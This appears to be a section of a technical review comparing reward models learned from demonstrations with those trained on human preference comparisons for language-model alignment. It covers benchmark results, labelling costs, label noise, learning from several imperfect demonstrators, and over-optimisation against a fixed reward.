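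Best-of-N tests the reward on the policy's own outputs, where a developer will use it. The gain depends on how much the candidates differ and on who judges the winner. Wiliński and colleagues' best-of-16 gains were modest, but their candidates were so alike that a perfect reward might not have done much better. Best-of-N also rarely tests the reward on the kinds of response that the policy seldom produces, which reinforcement learning can make more common. In the only direct comparison with a preference-trained model so far, the best reward in *Inverse-RLignment* did better on harmlessness but worse on helpfulness.

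The quality of the final policy matters most, but it depends on the optimiser, the KL penalty, the prompts and the starting model as well as the reward. A mediocre reward can therefore look good if the starting policy is weak. Some popular tests are also poor measures of how well a model writes. The Open LLM Leaderboard averages six benchmarks, and five of them are multiple choice. Only GSM8K, which tests grade-school mathematics, requires the model to write out an answer.

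### Accuracy on preference benchmarks

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Zeng and colleagues alternate between training the policy against the current reward model and refitting that model on pairs of demonstrations and the policy's newest outputs. For their dialogue experiment, they initialized both the policy and the reward model from an SFT-trained 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and took demonstrations from UltraChat, a public dialogue dataset.

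They then tested the rewards on RewardBench. For self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), they used the implicit reward, the log-ratio of the trained policy to its reference policy. The last column gives the MT-Bench score of the policy from the same round:

| Model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average | Policy's MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 37.3% | 50.1% | 62.2% | 74.1% | 55.9% | 5.37 |
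| SPIN, round 1 | 31.0% | 55.7% | 61.7% | 26.8% | 43.8% | 6.16 |
| SPIN, round 2 | 22.4% | 52.1% | 52.0% | 29.1% | 38.9% | 3.29 |
| Zeng and colleagues, round 1 | 83.4% | 58.6% | 50.2% | 81.7% | 68.5% | 6.33 |
| Zeng and colleagues, round 2 | 79.6% | 62.7% | 48.9% | 87.9% | 69.8% | 6.60 |

The average rose by 14 points, mostly because of Chat, where the starting model did worse than chance. Accuracy on Safety fell to about chance. Many Safety pairs compare a refusal of a harmful request with an answer that complies. UltraChat consists mostly of ordinary helpful dialogue, so its demonstrations probably did little to train the reward model to favour refusals. Preference data without safety comparisons would have the same gap, but a developer can fill it by labelling more pairs of existing outputs, whereas filling it with demonstrations would require someone to write good refusals.

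Zeng and colleagues did not train a Bradley–Terry model on human comparisons starting from the same Mistral network, so the 20-point gap to the leading preference-trained models reflects differences in data quantity, network size and training recipe as well as the effect of the labels.

Zeng and colleagues' 70% comes from the first version of RewardBench, because they published their results three months before the harder RewardBench 2 came out. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that existing reward models score about 20 points lower on average on RewardBench 2, but that average doesn't predict how far the score of Zeng and colleagues' model would fall. *Skywork-Reward-V2* also finds that scores on RewardBench 2 correlate better with results from best-of-N and reinforcement learning, and *ResponseRank* (2025) uses the benchmark for this reason.

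Preference-trained models that output a score now also compete with language models that write a judgement. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a benchmark of legal answers, compares three families: general language models prompted to judge, language models fine-tuned to judge, and networks fine-tuned to output a single score. Rewards learned from demonstrations are usually of the last type. A prompted judge is a strong alternative to them because it needs neither new preference comparisons nor training, so it makes sense for a developer who wants to avoid labelling to test one before training a reward on demonstrations.

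### When the policy improves and its implicit reward does not

*Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) used the maximum-entropy formulation that Zeng and colleagues, a team with some of the same members, later built on. It proposes two algorithms. Reward-learning fine-tuning (RFT) trains an explicit reward model. Implicit reward-learning fine-tuning (IRFT) trains only the policy, and $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ replaces the reward in the maximum-entropy gradient. In practice, IRFT applies a logistic loss to the difference between the log-ratios of a demonstration and a model output. It divides the demonstrations into $T$ parts and samples new model outputs as negatives before training on each part. With $T = 1$, IRFT is the same as one round of SPIN, so the design choice is how often to refresh the negatives.

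Li and colleagues tested the implicit reward on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset they had not trained on. It ranked 42.6% of pairs correctly after SFT, 42.8% after SPIN, and 55.6% after IRFT with five refreshes. Random guessing would get 50%, so the reward did worse than chance after SFT and SPIN and only slightly better after IRFT. Li and colleagues included no preference-trained model for comparison.

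Zeng and colleagues also found that SPIN's implicit reward ranked responses worse than chance. But SPIN's first round raised the policy's MT-Bench score from 5.37 to 6.16 while the reward's accuracy fell from 55.9% to 43.8%. Training can make a policy write better without making its probabilities useful for judging text it didn't write. The implicit reward sums a log-ratio over every token, so an unfamiliar phrase in a good answer can outweigh its content. Low benchmark accuracy is therefore weak evidence against a method that never uses its reward to score other texts, but stronger evidence against a reward that a developer plans to use in best-of-N or reinforcement learning.

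### A 91% accuracy on the contrast used in training

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reward Scaling for LLM Alignment* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) reports a much higher accuracy, but on the much narrower task of training models to refuse harmful requests. Cheng and colleagues collected 1,000 harmful instructions in each of seven categories, such as insults, crime and privacy, and had a language model write refusals to use as demonstrations. They trained a separate reward model for each category, using Li and colleagues' formulation. These reward models ranked the refusal above the model's ordinary reply in 91.1% of pairs. On the same pairs, a reward model from OpenAI averaged about 81% and one from Anthropic about 84%.

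The test pairs have the same form as the training pairs. There are 1,000 test prompts per category, as many as in the training data, and Cheng and colleagues don't describe them as held out. The prompt for writing refusals specified a chain of short drafts of at most five words each, followed by a separator and the final answer. Ordinary replies seldom have this layout, so a classifier could do well by recognising it. Some of the demonstrations are also poor. One responds to the claim that rural children are less intelligent than city children by refusing on the grounds of a "language barrier". The test counts a reward model as accurate when it ranks this refusal above a thoughtful correction of the stereotype.

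### The quality of the trained policy

Zeng and colleagues' policies improved on every overall measure they report. For dialogue, they trained the policy with an online form of DPO. The policy generated 32 responses to each prompt, the reward model scored them, and DPO trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring pair. After two rounds, MT-Bench rose from 5.37 to 6.60, and the Open LLM Leaderboard average rose from 60.03% to 62.76%. Nearly two-thirds of the leaderboard gain came from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 59.72% to 58.10%.

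Zeng and colleagues' baselines were the starting model and SPIN, neither of which used preference comparisons in that experiment. SPIN was also a weak baseline, since its score dropped to 3.29 on MT-Bench in the second round. Chen and colleagues' SPIN run reached 6.78 with a model of the same size, higher than Zeng and colleagues' best result. The starting models and settings differ, so this doesn't show that SPIN is better, but it suggests that Zeng and colleagues' SPIN run was badly tuned.

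The summarisation experiment used two Pythia models, with 10,000 of the larger model's summaries as demonstrations for the smaller one, and trained the policy with proximal policy optimisation. The small model's win rate against the demonstrator, as judged by a GPT-4 model, rose from 24% after SFT to 33%. Over successive rounds, the reward model also became more accurate on human comparisons of summaries that it had not trained on. This is better evidence that the reward ranks responses by quality than the dialogue results are, because people labelled the summary pairs directly. However, human comparisons had already shaped the demonstrator, so the experiment shows that a demonstration-derived reward can recover part of a preference-trained model's behaviour, but not that it can replace the comparisons.

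Li and colleagues' test of RFT also relied on preference labels. They fine-tuned a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on the preferred responses in Anthropic's helpful and harmless data. They scored those responses with Beaver, a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences, and kept the 10,000 highest-scoring ones as demonstrations. RFT trained a smaller Pythia reward model on them once and optimised the policy against it. The policy beat SFT, but the evaluation also used Beaver. The comparison is fair because both methods used the same 10,000 demonstrations, but it doesn't show how RFT would do on demonstrations that weren't filtered by a preference model.

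IRFT's gains on the leaderboard were small. With four epochs of training and five refreshes per pass, it raised a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model's score from 59.48 to 61.03. Two rounds of SPIN, which also make four epochs, reached 61.02. With eight refreshes, IRFT scored 60.25, so the number of refreshes affected the score more than the choice between IRFT and SPIN. Li and colleagues chose that number using leaderboard scores, which slightly favours their method. On the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, the best IRFT result was 37.69, against 37.27 for both SFT and the untrained starting point.

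### Do demonstrations beat preference data?

Cheng and colleagues write in their abstract that recent research shows "single-response demonstrations can outperform pairwise preference data", and their introduction cites Li and colleagues for this. But Li and colleagues compared their methods with SFT, SPIN and the starting models, not with a baseline trained on preference comparisons. Li and colleagues' results support the weaker claim that learning a reward from demonstrations can beat plain SFT on the same demonstrations. Other results, such as Sun and van der Schaar's on harmlessness and SPIN's win over DPO, give the stronger claim some support, but in both cases a language model wrote the demonstrations and the preference baseline may have been weak.

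Cheng and colleagues' own experiments come closer to testing it. They trained policies with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The version labelled GRPO used a corpus of preference data, and the version labelled IRL used the seven demonstration-derived reward models. STAIR, a rival safety method, also uses the preference corpus and rewards individual reasoning steps. StrongReject scores range from 0 to 1 and measure how safely a model behaves under jailbreak attacks. The WildChat column gives the share of toxic prompts that the model refuses.

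| Method | Llama 8B, StrongReject | Llama 8B, WildChat | Qwen 7B, StrongReject | Qwen 7B, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, preference data | 0.81 | 55.6% | 0.52 | 56.1% |
| STAIR, preference data | 0.88 | 69.9% | 0.85 | 80.6% |
| IRL, demonstrations | 0.89 | 67.5% | 0.60 | 72.0% |
| IRL with dynamic scaling | 0.94 | 74.2% | 0.88 | 81.5% |

The IRL rows show better results than the GRPO rows, but the training data differ in more than the type of label. The preference corpus covers general helpfulness as well as safety, whereas every demonstration is a refusal of a harmful request. Three of the four harmlessness tests count refusals. A reward model trained on 7,000 comparisons between refusals and harmful replies might have done just as well. Without dynamic scaling, the IRL policy did much worse than STAIR on Qwen and about the same on Llama.

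Dynamic scaling multiplies the GRPO rewards for each prompt by a coefficient $\alpha$, which is the product of two factors. The first is $\sigma(\delta)/\sigma(\bar\delta)$, where $\delta$ measures how much the policy's response differs in meaning from the demonstration and $\bar\delta$ is the category's average. If $\delta$ lies between 0 and 1, this factor stays between 0.68 and 1.46. The second factor is shared by the whole category. It compares the average gap between the demonstrations' rewards and the policy's rewards, calculated with outliers, to the same average without them. Cheng and colleagues say in one place that the scheme gives easy examples more weight and in another that it concentrates on the hardest ones.

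The scaling coefficient is the same for every response to a prompt, so it changes only how much each prompt counts in training, not how the reward ranks responses. On Qwen, replacing the preference reward with demonstration-derived ones raised StrongReject by 0.08, and the scaling then raised it by another 0.28. Most of the improvement over the GRPO baseline therefore came from the scaling rather than from better ranking. It's surprising that such a modest reweighting had such a large effect, and the table gives no error bars.

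Developers continue to use preference rewards on much larger models. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) train a 106-billion-parameter model in eight stages, starting with SFT on 9 million examples and ending with reinforcement learning on a preference reward. They use this reward last because they consider it the easiest to game, and a late stage gives the policy less time to exploit it. On Arena-Hard v2, a test with open-ended prompts, this stage raised the win rate from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. The official model built on the same base still did better on creative writing, at 60.3%. Zeng, Li and Cheng's teams trained policies of at most 8 billion parameters, so their results don't show whether a reward learned from the SFT data could add a comparable gain after such extensive SFT.

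### Ranking models and ranking one model's answers

A reward can be good at telling a strong model's answers from a weak model's and still be poor at choosing between two answers from the strong one. Suppose a response has a quality $q$ and a degree $t$ of resemblance to the demonstrator's style, and the reward is $q + ct$. Within each model, $q$ and $t$ are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The strong model is 2 units higher than the weak one on both, because it is better and also writes more like the demonstrator. The table shows how often the reward picks the response with the higher quality:

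| Weight on style, $c$ | One answer from each model | Two answers from the same model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (quality only) | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 93% | 75% |
| 2 | 91% | 65% |
| 4 | 89% | 58% |
| Style only | 86% | 50% |

A reward that ignores quality ranks 86% of pairs correctly when the two answers come from different models, because style predicts which model wrote an answer and the stronger model's answer is usually better. When both answers come from the same model, it does no better than chance. Increasing the weight on style from 1 to 4 lowers accuracy by 4 points on pairs from different models and by 17 points on pairs from the same model, so the drop looks small on a benchmark that mostly compares different models.

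Best-of-N and GRPO depend entirely on the second column, since both compare one policy's responses to the same prompt. Preference models usually train on this kind of comparison, where the author's style doesn't reveal which response won. Some preference datasets, including UltraFeedback, mix answers from many models, so a Bradley–Terry model can also learn which model's style tends to win. But the stronger model's answer sometimes loses in those datasets, and these examples train the reward model not to rely on style alone. Demonstration data has no such examples because the demonstrator's response always wins.

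RM-Bench tests something closer to the second column. According to *Skywork-Reward-V2*, the responses in each RM-Bench pair differ only slightly, for example by a few words that introduce a factual error, and the benchmark's designers control the style of the responses. A demonstration-derived reward's score on RM-Bench would be more informative than its average on RewardBench, but Zeng and colleagues do not report one.

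Their RewardBench results fit the pattern in the table. The Chat category mostly pairs answers from models of very different strength, while Chat Hard contains closer pairs, some designed to mislead a judge. The demonstration-derived reward scored 79.6% on Chat and 62.7% on Chat Hard. From the first round to the second, Chat fell by 4 points and Chat Hard rose by 4. One would expect this if the improved policy's outputs served as harder negatives and made the reward model rely less on obvious differences between authors, although two rounds are too few to establish a trend.

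## What do demonstrations cost, and how good must they be?

Professionals take roughly four times as long to produce a piece of work as to judge one, so a developer who pays for both gets about four comparisons for the price of one demonstration. Demonstrations can still be cheaper if they already exist, or if each one improves the reward model more than four comparisons would. But the assumption that a demonstration is better than the policy's response becomes less reliable as the policy improves.

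### Writing a response against comparing two

InstructGPT's demonstrations were more laborious to produce than its rankings, and they covered fewer than half as many prompts. *From Instructions to Intrinsic Human Values* (2023), a survey of alignment methods, attributes the limited size of demonstration datasets to labour costs, and adds that people struggle to write professional answers for some tasks.

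Comparing short chat replies is quick and cheap. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 people made 2,100 judgements on each of two datasets, averaging just under a minute per judgement, or about six minutes when they also explained their reasons aloud. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) paid crowd workers $18 an hour and spent $1,000 on 2,000 rankings and 4,000 ratings, or about 17 cents per label.

Prices for expert labels are harder to find. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) used annotators hired through the data company Scale AI and reports only that pay depends on the project, required skills and local cost of living. The most useful public figures come from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark of work tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks and produced a deliverable for each, such as a report or a spreadsheet.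 On a subset of 220 tasks, producing the deliverable took 404 minutes on average, worth $361 at the median wage for the occupation. Grading took another expert 109 minutes, worth $86.

These figures are rough. The experts reported their own writing times, which other experts checked. Software recorded the grading times. Elsewhere the same paper gives a mean writing time of 9.5 hours for these tasks, which would raise the ratio of writing time to grading time from 3.7 to 5.2. Median wages also understate what such experienced people charge.

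The 109 minutes covers only the first time an expert graded a task. A second comparison on the same task should take less, because the expert already knows the files. *HelpSteer* (2023) argues against comparisons because the work grows with the square of the number of responses per prompt, but this is true only if annotators judge each pair separately. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers ranked up to nine responses in one pass.

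### What $100,000 buys

Suppose a developer has $100,000 to spend on professional tasks like those in GDPval. Assume that the prompts and reference files already exist, that labour costs what Patwardhan and colleagues estimate, that comparing two outputs takes one grading session, and that sampling negatives from the policy is free.

| Label | Price | Number for $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert demonstration | $361 | 277 |
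| Expert demonstration, checked by a second expert | $447 | 223 |
| Comparison by one expert | $86 | 1,162 |
| Comparison by three experts | $258 | 387 |
| Existing document, checked by an expert | $86 | 1,162 |
| GPT-5's answer, used as a demonstration | $0.76 | about 131,000 |

Quality control narrows the price gap between demonstrations and comparisons. Without it, one demonstration costs as much as 4.2 comparisons. With a second reader for each demonstration and three judges for each comparison, the ratio falls to 1.7. Builders of open preference datasets pay for this kind of control. *HelpSteer2* (2024) has two responses to each of 10,681 prompts. Up to five people rated each response, and at least two more reviewed each rating. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) uses three to five annotators per comparison.

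The last row follows from Patwardhan and colleagues' estimate that GPT-5 produced a deliverable for 1/474 of the expert's cost. But a language model can also supply comparisons. The study's automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. If a developer is willing to use a model's judgement, demonstrations lose most of their cost advantage.

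### What one label teaches

A developer can pair one demonstration with any number of model outputs, so 277 demonstrations can become 27,700 training pairs. The extra pairs reduce only part of the uncertainty. Recall that the reward's gradient is an average over demonstrations minus an average over model outputs. With $n$ demonstrations and $m$ independent outputs for each, the variance of the estimate is

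$$\frac{\sigma_\mu^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_\pi^2}{nm},$$

where $\sigma_\mu^2$ and $\sigma_\pi^2$ are the variances of a single demonstration's and a single output's contribution. If these are equal, going from one output per demonstration to ten cuts the variance by 45%, and going from ten to infinitely many cuts it by only another 9%. Shaikh and colleagues found a similar pattern. Ten negatives per demonstration gave a win rate about 21% higher than two, and more than ten added little. The error bound that Zeng and colleagues proved likewise depends on the number of demonstrations and not on the number of pairs.

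The extra pairs also repeat one person's judgement. If the demonstration contains a mistake, all 100 pairs reward it.

Pairs with an obvious winner provide little information, even when they are labeled correctly. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a comparison in which one response wins with probability $p$ has Fisher information $p(1-p)$ about the difference between the two scores, a measure of how precisely the data can determine that difference. This is 0.25 for an even match and about 0.01 when $p = 0.99$. Once the reward model favors demonstrations over policy outputs with probability 0.99, about 25 such pairs provide as much information about a score difference as one evenly matched comparison. The evenly matched comparison is also between two outputs that the policy produced.

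A comparison can only choose between the responses on offer, so it cannot select the kind of answer the developer wants if the model never writes one. Shaikh and colleagues tested this by training a 7-billion-parameter model to write emails as one member of their team would, using four demonstrations. The same person also compared 500 pairs of outputs. DPO on these pairs gave no improvement when the outputs came from the original model. When the outputs came from a model already fine-tuned on the demonstrations, it still took more than 500 pairs to match the four demonstrations.

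At a minute per judgement, 500 comparisons take more than eight hours, so the four emails would take less time even if each took two hours to write. This is the best case for demonstrations, since the goal was to match one person's style and that person's emails define it. It is also a preliminary test with a single annotator. Even when the goal was one person's style, adding demonstrations brought diminishing returns. In a separate test on ten of 20 authors, those who wrote emails and blog posts, the win rate was about 12% higher with the first few demonstrations than with one, and only about 15% higher with all seven.

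### Demonstrations that already exist

Sun and van der Schaar argue that demonstrations are "readily available" in many applications. A hospital has patients' records with doctors' diagnoses and prescriptions, and a company has transcripts of its best support agents. Such an organisation could train a reward model without showing private data to outside annotators.

An archive usually holds the response without the full prompt. A doctor may have chosen a drug because of something the patient said that nobody wrote down. If the model sees only the written record, a discriminator can recognise the doctor's answers by the information the model lacked, and training a policy on this reward would push it to invent such details. Supplying the context takes work. GDPval's tasks each went through an average of five human reviews, and when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their length,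 GPT-5's results got worse.

Archived work also shows what somebody did, which may not be what they should have done. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which reuses GDPval's expert deliverables as reference points, explicitly doesn't assume they are free of errors. Having an expert check each document costs about as much as a comparison, so the table gives both the same price. Checking doesn't remove every error, as *Counting the Bandages* (2026) points out in its re-analysis of GDPval's review times.

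Privacy is more a reason to avoid outside annotators than to avoid comparisons, because the hospital's own doctors can compare two outputs. Sun and van der Schaar's experiments don't test the private setting, since they sent their prompts to GPT-4 through OpenAI's service. The service's content filter blocked some harmlessness prompts, presumably including many where a good answer mattered most.

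Comparisons can also be a by-product, as when a chat service shows a user two answers and asks which is better. These labels are cheap but noisy, so *Users as Annotators* (2025) estimates how attentive each user is and filters the data accordingly.

Editing falls between writing and judging. Shaikh and colleagues let participants start from GPT-4's drafts, and participants often changed nearly half of the text. An edited draft is a demonstration, and it also gives a real comparison, because the person saw the original and chose to change it. The two versions share much of their wording, so a discriminator has fewer clues about who wrote each one. Editing won't always save time, though. *Joules-to-GDP* notes that experts can take longer on individual tasks with AI than without it.

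In most experiments so far, the demonstrations came from another language model rather than from an archive or a person. This makes them almost free, but the reward then measures how a stronger model differs from a weaker one, and training on it is a form of distillation (teaching a small model to imitate a large one). Developers usually train those stronger models on human preferences, so somebody else has already paid for the comparisons. These experiments provide little evidence about what a reward model would learn from 277 human experts' reports.

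### Noise in the two kinds of label

Sun and van der Schaar also claim that demonstrations are always higher quality and less noisy than preference labels. They are right that preference labels are noisy, especially when both responses come from the same model. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that annotators' preferences diverged on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

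*HelpSteer2* itself reports a kappa of 0.706 for helpfulness ratings after quality control. The two figures measure slightly different things, but much of the gap probably comes from that quality control, which kept the three ratings that agreed most and removed annotators who often disagreed with others. Selecting ratings this way raises agreement even when the labels are meaningless. For example, if five people each toss a coin, at least three results always match.

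If every pair has a right answer and each annotator finds it independently with the same probability $q$, two annotators agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$. Under this rough model, the 71% agreement in GDPval implies $q = 0.82$, so about 18% of single labels are wrong. A majority vote of three would be wrong about 8% of the time.

GDPval also lets us estimate how often the rule that the demonstration always wins is wrong, because the graders compared the experts' work with the models' work without knowing which was which. They preferred the model's deliverable in 12.5% of comparisons for GPT-4o, 29.1% for o4-mini, 35.2% for o3 and 39.0% for GPT-5. Going by their judgments, the rule would mislabel about two pairs in five if GPT-5 were the policy. The graders were sometimes wrong to prefer the model, and sometimes wrong to prefer the expert. When other experts re-examined the tasks that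 GPT-5 had lost, they preferred its work in about 23% of their ratings. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would presumably beat the experts more often.

Labels that rank a demonstration above a policy sample are wrong when the policy's answer is better. Drawing more samples doesn't reduce this error, because the policy keeps producing better answers at the same rate, whereas adding judges does reduce the error in a comparison. Disagreement doesn't reveal the error in demonstration labels either. When two annotators choose different winners, at least one label is doubtful, but two experts who write different reports may both be right.

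Some noise in demonstrations doesn't change how the reward ranks responses. Suppose that 30% of the time the demonstrator is careless and writes whatever the model would have written. The ratio $\mu/\pi$ becomes $0.3 + 0.7\,\mu/\pi$, and in the three-response example the logits for A, B and C shrink from 1.10, 0 and −1.61 to 0.88, 0 and −0.82, which leaves their order the same. Random errors in comparisons also shrink the score differences without reversing them, as long as annotators are right more often than not. Systematic errors are worse in both demonstrations and comparisons. If most demonstrators share a misconception that the model lacks, responses containing it get a higher reward, and collecting more demonstrations from them only makes the classifier more confident.

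Can a policy still surpass its demonstrator? Shaikh and colleagues give a condition under which it must. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy under the true reward $r$ with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, let $J^*$ be its penalised score, and let $\hat\pi$ be the trained policy. Then $\hat\pi$ beats the demonstrator's average reward if

$$J^* - \mathbb{E}_\mu[r] > \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

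The condition follows by rearranging the definition of the penalised score, so it holds exactly when the policy is better than the demonstrator. The policy can surpass the demonstrator when the demonstrator is far from optimal and the trained policy is close to $\pi^*$. Nobody can check the condition in practice, because $\pi^*$ and the true reward are unknown.

### Learning from several imperfect demonstrators

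When no single demonstrator is good enough, several weak ones may still be informative together. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, start by declaring how far each demonstrator might fall short of the best possible behaviour. For a single prompt, the shortfall of demonstrator $k$ under a reward $r$ is

$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(r,\mu_k) = \max_y r(y) - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu_k}[r(y)].$$

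The feasible reward set consists of the rewards for which this is at most the declared level $\epsilon_k$ for every demonstrator.

Suppose one demonstrator writes A or B with equal probability and another writes A or C with equal probability. Three candidate rewards each give 1 to a single response and 0 to the other two, and we declare that each demonstrator's expected reward is at most 0.5 below the best possible. The first demonstrator rules out the reward for C, under which their shortfall would be 1, and the second rules out the reward for B for the same reason. Only the reward for A remains, even though each demonstrator writes A only half the time.

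The declared levels strongly affect which rewards the demonstrators rule out. At 0.4, the demonstrators would also rule out the reward for A, since each demonstrator falls short by 0.5 under it. At 1, they would rule out nothing.

Kim and colleagues prove that adding a demonstrator never enlarges the feasible set of rewards. They also prove that the set can come close to the right one even if no demonstrator is near-optimal, provided that their combined mistakes rule out every wrong reward. They tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 hidden shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew one. Going from one demonstrator to 20 cut the shortfall of the best policy under the learned reward from 0.389 to 0.043. A maximum-entropy method that fitted one reward to all the data barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550.

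In their language-model experiment, Kim and colleagues used arithmetic problems that require one to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five artificial demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to score responses, then measured how often it scored a fully correct answer above one with a single wrong tool name. Their method's accuracy rose from 63.7% with one demonstrator to 75.2% with all five, and averaged 70.2% over the different numbers of demonstrators. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32.3%, which is worse than chance.

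It isn't clear that the declared levels produced this gain. Kim and colleagues set all five to 0.1, so the levels carried no information about who was better. Their method also maximises the demonstrators' lead over a baseline that writes the placeholder "unknown" for every tool, in order to choose among the feasible rewards. With five demonstrators, the correct tool appears in 20% of the demonstrations of any given step and never in the baseline, while the placeholder appears in 80% of the demonstrations and always in the baseline. Frequency alone favours the placeholder, but the contrast with the baseline favours the correct tool. A discriminator trained with the baseline's outputs as negative samples would also rank the correct tool higher, since the placeholder's ideal logit is $\log 0.8$, or −0.22, and the correct tool's has no upper limit. Kim and colleagues compared their method only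 with the maximum-entropy method in this experiment, so the benefit may come mostly from using the baseline's outputs as negatives.

The test is also very different from ordinary writing. The demonstrators differ from the baseline only in tool names, so their styles don't differ, and nobody trained a policy on the resulting scores. The theory also requires an upper bound on each demonstrator's shortfall, which developers rarely have. Kim and colleagues suggest treating the bound as a setting and tightening it gradually while monitoring performance on validation data. For open-ended text, measuring that performance would usually require people to compare responses.

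## What happens when a policy is optimised hard against a fixed demonstration-derived reward?

The policy's quality rises, peaks and then falls, as it does with a preference reward model. A fixed discriminator also keeps rewarding the differences it learned between the demonstrations and the starting policy's outputs, even after the policy has eliminated them. In the most detailed experiment so far, this made responses nearly three times as long as the demonstrations and erased most of the gains from SFT.

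### Over-optimisation curves for preference reward models

Gao and colleagues, whose large "gold" reward model stood in for human judges, found that two short formulas describe how the gold score changes as a policy moves away from its starting point. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$ as the distance moved, they are

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

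The constants $a$ and $b$ take different values for the two methods. Roughly, $a$ sets how fast quality rises at first and $b$ sets how soon it starts to fall. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = a/2b$. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, the peak is at $d = 2$, or 4 nats, and quality returns to its starting level at 16 nats. Halving $b$ moves the peak to 16 nats and doubles its height. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and falls more slowly.

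Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it at N = 60,000, a KL divergence of about 10 nats. As their reward models grew from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, $b$ shrank smoothly. Reward models of any size barely beat chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N for the same gain, so a KL value that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other.

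Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mainly to responses unlike those the reward model saw in training. In their example, longer answers were always better in the training data, so the model learns to prefer them, and optimisation then produces answers far longer than any in that data. Noise alone can't explain the fall. If the learned reward were the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the quality, a response that scored 2 points above average would on average be 1 point better than average. Half the gain in score would be noise, but quality would never decline.

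"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" gives a best-of-N example using the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With N = 10, a small reward model picked "A sponge". With N = 100, it picked a sentence about a tornado, which raised the learned score from 0.23 to 0.90 and lowered the gold score from 0.48 to −0.34. Results for single prompts are erratic (at N = 30,000 the winner was a passable answer about potholes), and smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

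*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning formula to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4 win rates in place of gold scores. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL. Adding a correction for length changed the curve but didn't remove the decline, and may have made it worse.

Aouad and colleagues also accounted for the amount of data. Their theory sets the KL budget at about $\log(pM)$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. A smaller budget wastes data, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. The formula fitted the peak gold score closely from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and still fitted well after they added noise that flipped a third of the labels. They tested best-of-N and a reweighting of samples from the starting policy,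 but did not train a policy.

The theory also assumes that whoever chose the pairs knew nothing about the responses' quality. Demonstration pairs violate this assumption by design, since one response in each pair is included because an expert wrote it. The number of demonstrations therefore can't simply replace $M$ in the formula.

### Why a frozen discriminator has a further weakness

A preference model becomes less accurate as optimisation changes the policy's responses, but the human preferences it is meant to predict stay the same. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that a reward model fitted to the SFT policy's outputs can lead to the wrong policy even with unlimited comparisons. A network that can't represent human preferences exactly will fit them best on the responses in its data, and the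 policy soon writes different ones. A network flexible enough to learn those preferences everywhere would not have this problem.

A discriminator's ideal logit is $\log(\mu/\pi)$, where $\mu$ is the demonstration distribution and $\pi$ is the policy, so its target changes as the policy changes. Once the policy has moved, even a classifier that was perfect when frozen estimates the ratio for the earlier policy.

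Length again makes a simple example. Suppose demonstrations average 532 tokens and the starting policy's responses 400, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 150. The logarithm of the ratio is then a straight line in the length $\ell$:

$$\log\frac{\mu(\ell)}{\pi(\ell)} = \frac{532-400}{150^2}\,(\ell - 466) \approx 0.0059\,(\ell - 466).$$

A response of 532 tokens scores 0.39 and one of 1,480 tokens scores 5.95, although the demonstrator almost never writes anything that long. The higher score is correct, because the starting policy is even less likely to write a response of that length. Training the policy against this reward with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ moves its average length to $400 + 132/\beta$ tokens, which is 532 at $\beta = 1$, 664 at $\beta = 0.5$ and 1,720 at $\beta = 0.1$.

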